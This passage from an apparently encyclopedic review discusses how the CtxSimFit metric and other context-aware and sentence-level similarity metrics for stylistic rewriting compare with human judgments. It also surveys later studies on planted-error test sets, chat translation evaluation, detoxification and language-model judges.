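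Scores of this type have a mixed record on machine-written text. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) reports that coherence models that do well on artificial tests, such as spotting inserted or shuffled sentences, can do poorly on real generated text. It cites a study of summaries in which such scores correlated only weakly with human judgments. CtxSimFit might still work better than its parts, since BERTScore supplies information that NSP lacks. But NSP's weakness is another reason to confirm the high correlations on new data.

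### Should researchers drop sentence-level metrics?

Yerukola and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using meaning-preservation metrics that ignore context for stylistic rewriting, arguing that such metrics will always conflict with changes of style. They also called for better ways to model what a speaker is trying to achieve.

Sentence-level similarity metrics correlate poorly with overall fit, so they can't replace judgments of fit. They are still useful for their intended purpose of measuring how much of the original survives, particularly in formality transfer, where the content is supposed to stay the same. A low similarity score may mean that the rewrite invented an opinion or dropped a joke, but a useful clarification can also lower the score.

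CtxSimFit itself relies on this information, since half of it is BERTScore between the original sentence and the rewrite, a non-contextual metric of meaning preservation. Without that half, only NSP would remain, and the team's own comparison suggests that its correlation with human judgments would be close to zero. It makes more sense to report sentence-level similarity beside separate measures of style and fit than to treat it as conclusive evidence about meaning. Other researchers have since studied how well these measures work, including Pauli and two co-authors (2025) in *Mind the Style Gap*.

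## Later research and the paper's reception

### Similarity metrics on harder examples

Researchers had objected for years that similarity metrics can't distinguish changes in style from changes in content. Yet the metrics' scores matched human ratings of rewriting systems' output fairly well, and language models did no better as judges. Pauli and two co-authors suspected that the test data explained this. If the good rewrites in a dataset stay close to the original and the bad ones don't, a metric can pick out the good ones without detecting any errors.

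They built 500 samples to break that link and described them in the first version of their paper, *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (2025). Each source sentence has two rewrites. One changes the style a lot but keeps the content. The other changes the style less and stays closer to the original wording, but contains a deliberate error, such as a swapped or invented fact. The samples cover six tasks, including formality, sentiment and detoxification. The team wrote 100 by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

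Three workers rated how well each rewrite preserved the content. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, compared with 0.43 for Yerukola's workers on intended meaning. The difference is probably because a planted error is easier to spot than a subtle change of intent.

In one sample, the task is to make the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. The rewrite meant to be faithful is "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch." The one with the error is "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady." The simple version of ROUGE used for the Friday meeting gives:

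- right people: 2 × 3 / (7 + 12) ≈ 0.32
- wrong person: 2 × 6 / (7 + 11) ≈ 0.67

The rewrite with the wrong person scores twice as high. The other rewrite is not entirely faithful either, since the original headline doesn't mention stronger ties. As with the praise for *Spectre*, it is hard to separate a more positive style from a new claim.

In that first version, Pauli and colleagues reported the following Pearson correlations with human ratings of content preservation. Pearson's measure uses the ratings themselves instead of their ranks. The figures for rewriting systems and for people are averages over several existing datasets:

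| Metric | Output of rewriting systems | Rewrites by people | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Prompted language model | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

BLEURT is a learned metric based on BERT. The prompted model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, received the source sentence, the target style and the rewrite, and gave a score from 1 to 5. BERTScore did better than this much larger model on the output of rewriting systems, but was almost useless on the new test set.

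The similarity metrics collapsed partly because the team designed the samples to defeat them, so the result doesn't predict how they would do on ordinary rewrites. But it does show that the metrics' good results elsewhere depended on the data. The samples can still be judged, since the prompted model did better on them than its average on the existing datasets.

This supports Yerukola et al.'s complaint that similarity metrics penalise legitimate changes, but it doesn't support the paper's remedy, because the samples are single sentences with no preceding text. The prompted model's advantage may come from being told the requested style, which neither BERTScore nor CtxSimFit uses.

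The results also suggest a weakness in CtxSimFit, half of which is BERTScore. Suppose the sentence before the headline had reported the Chinese president's arrival in Brazil. Either rewrite could plausibly follow it, so NSP would probably score the two similarly, and BERTScore would often determine which one CtxSimFit ranked higher. CtxSimFit's high correlations were measured on pairs of system outputs without planted errors. It could do much worse on pairs in which both rewrites suit the context but one gets a fact wrong.

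Pauli's team proposed a metric of their own that takes the target style into account. In the first version of the paper, the content score is:

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

The sum runs over the n tokens of the rewrite, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a small language model estimates its probability under three instructions: rewrite the source in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The formula takes the highest of the three probabilities for each token and averages their logarithms. A token therefore lowers the average only slightly if any instruction makes it likely. "First lady" should lower it a lot, because neither the headline nor the request for a positive tone makes the phrase likely.

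The metric would probably also heavily penalize the name "General John Allen", from one of the worked examples in Yerukola's prompts. The name came from the preceding sentence, which this metric doesn't use, so a justified clarification would look like an invention. Adding the context to all three instructions might solve this, but it could also make irrelevant details from the conversation look acceptable.

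In the final version, Pauli and the two co-authors reported that their style-aware method matched human judgments better than prompting a model of similar size did. That would make it a less compute-intensive alternative to a large judge model.

### Little sign of direct influence

The CtxSimFit metric does not seem to be widely used. As of December 2026, searches for its name on arXiv and the wider web find no study that uses it, tests it on new data or disputes it, only the paper itself and machine-written summaries of it. Such searches could miss a study that mentions the metric only in passing, but a widely used metric would be easy to find.

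The later evaluation studies closest to the paper's subject do not build on it either. The first version of Pauli's paper does not cite it, and neither do two other studies, one of chatbot replies and one of rewriting metrics in three languages.

The omission is more surprising in *LMStyle Benchmark* (Chen, 2024), which evaluates chatbots' styled replies within their conversations. Chen names Roy's team as the only earlier researchers to work on this problem. Roy and colleagues had complained in 2023 that style transfer usually ignores conversational context, so later interest in context is not by itself evidence of Yerukola's influence.

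### Scoring text in its conversation

Chen asked chatbots to answer a message in a formal, informal, positive or negative style. The task has no original reply to preserve, so Chen replaced meaning preservation with appropriateness, which covers fluency and how well a reply suits the message before it. Four workers rated four models' replies to 100 messages on a scale from 0 to 100.

The automatic score that correlated best with the human ratings was based on likelihood. A 7-billion-parameter version of Bloom estimated how probable the words of the reply were, given the message. Chen averaged this over the length of the reply so that long replies would not score lower just for being long. The Pearson correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.29, ranging from 0.12 for informal replies to 0.42 for negative ones.

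ChatGPT reached 0.23 when asked to grade the same replies out of 100. SBERT and BLEU, which compared each reply with the one in the original dialogue, reached 0.17 and 0.02.

Bloom's score works much like the NSP half of CtxSimFit, since both estimate whether a text belongs after the one before it. Chen's figures aren't directly comparable to the 0.85 that Yerukola's team reported, because Chen compared graded ratings of four replies and Yerukola's team compared wins and losses between two rewrites. Still, 0.29 is a weak correlation for the best of four methods, which gives little reason to expect a score for contextual fit to match human judgment closely.

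*Is Context Helpful for Chat Translation Evaluation?* (2024) tests more cleanly what context adds to a metric, using machine-translated conversations between customers and service agents. One of its metrics, COMET-20-QE, scores a translation against the source sentence without a human reference, much as rewriting metrics score a rewrite against the original. For agents' messages, which were translated out of English, adding two earlier sentences and their translations raised the metric's correlation with human ratings from 0.379 to 0.420.

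The researchers then replaced the real context with text from another conversation, as Yerukola's team had done when generating random-context rewrites. The correlation fell to between 0.296 and 0.364, depending on whether they replaced the source sentences, the translations or both. These correlations were all lower than the one without context, so the improvement came from relevant information and not just from a longer input.

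But context lowered the correlation for messages translated into English, and it did not improve a second metric that compared translations with a human reference. The benefit was largest for messages of 20 characters or fewer. In the English–German data, context helped with sentences whose pronouns, verb forms or level of formality depended on earlier text, and hurt with the rest.

The same may be true of rewriting. A metric can hardly score a rewrite of "For the latter, not the former" properly without the previous comment, but a self-contained sentence may not need context, and adding it could obscure an error. Yerukola et al. added context to every example and reported averages by task, so their results can't show which sentences needed it.

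Context also helped language models evaluate translations. Adding eight earlier messages to GPT-4's prompt raised the correlation between its scores and human ratings from 0.642 to 0.655 on a sample of 1,000 English–German sentences. For imperfect translations, the correlation rose from 0.512 to 0.560. Both gains are small, but the second matters more because the main reason to evaluate translations is to find errors.

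### Detoxification and language-model judges

Much recent work on detoxification still uses isolated sentences. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics for detoxification and sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali. The researchers checked three kinds of evaluation against human judgments: established rewriting metrics, newer metrics from other language tasks, and language models as judges. The newer metrics and the language models gave better insight into the rewrites than the established metrics, and combinations of metrics showed further promise.

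That study judged rewrites only against the source sentence, and none of its metrics used the preceding text. Adding that text would be technically simple with a language model as the judge, since it only has to go into the prompt. Finding the text is harder, because a dataset of isolated toxic sentences no longer contains the messages they answered, and a better judge can't recover them.

New resources such as ParaTox, a benchmark of matched toxic and non-toxic sentences, continue this practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *CausalDetox*, where they wanted to stop a language model from producing toxic text, not to help people reword their messages. Their method adjusts the parts of the model that they identified as causing the toxicity. They called one version "context-aware", meaning that the adjustment varies with the input, not that the model reads an earlier turn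 in a conversation.

Some kinds of detoxification may not require context. Researchers often count swearing as toxic even when it is aimed at nobody, and a system can usually delete a swearword from an enthusiastic film review without reading anything else. Context matters more when the offence lies in what the speaker implies, as in the joke about the sore throat. Results from datasets that consist mostly of swearing may therefore be weak evidence of how well systems handle the harder cases in Yerukola's study.

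Language-model judges have also made it easier to score intent and style separately. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites people's chatbot prompts in the voices of invented personas. The judge, MiniMax-M2.5, rated 96.6% of the rewrites as keeping the original intent, 67.1% as adopting the persona's style and 64.9% as doing both.

These figures imply that 64.9 / 67.1 ≈ 96.7% of the rewrites that adopted the style kept the intent, compared with (96.6 − 64.9) / (100 − 67.1) ≈ 96.4% of those that did not. According to this judge, then, successful restyling did not make rewrites less likely to keep the intent, whereas a similarity metric would probably have penalised it. However, a lenient judge could produce the same pattern by passing nearly everything on intent. Testing the judge on rewrites with planted errors, as Pauli's team did, would be a more demanding check.

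### Rewriting with newer models

Some newer systems routinely include context when restyling text. *One Agent to Serve All* (2025) describes an assistant that answers questions in the styles of many different online accounts. To create styled answers, its developers gave a language model the original answer, the question, the accompanying context, a description of the style, and examples of an author's replies to comments. They instructed the model to keep the answer factually correct. This is close to what Yerukola's team recommended, though the text being restyled is an assistant's answer rather than a person's own message.

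No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 human comparison using current models, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-NeoX are long out of date. Newer models may add fewer unwanted details when given the context and produce less awkward rewrites without it. Either change could affect how strongly people prefer contextual rewrites.

Even a much better model would need the earlier comment to interpret an ambiguous reply like the one about *Spectre*. Without that comment, the model could at least keep the ambiguity or generate a question about what the words refer to, instead of making up an answer.

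### Yerukola's later work

Yerukola has continued to study meaning that depends on more than the words themselves. She wrote *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2024) with Saujas Vaduguru, Daniel Fried and Maarten Sap. The paper tests whether language models understand non-literal intent by examining the responses they generate. Its title is an example of such intent, since people usually ask the question to mean "obviously, yes".

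Yerukola was also one of the two lead authors of *NormAd* (2024), a benchmark for how well language models adapt to different cultures. It extends the idea of context beyond the previous turn in a conversation to the social norms of the people involved, which a speaker may never state.
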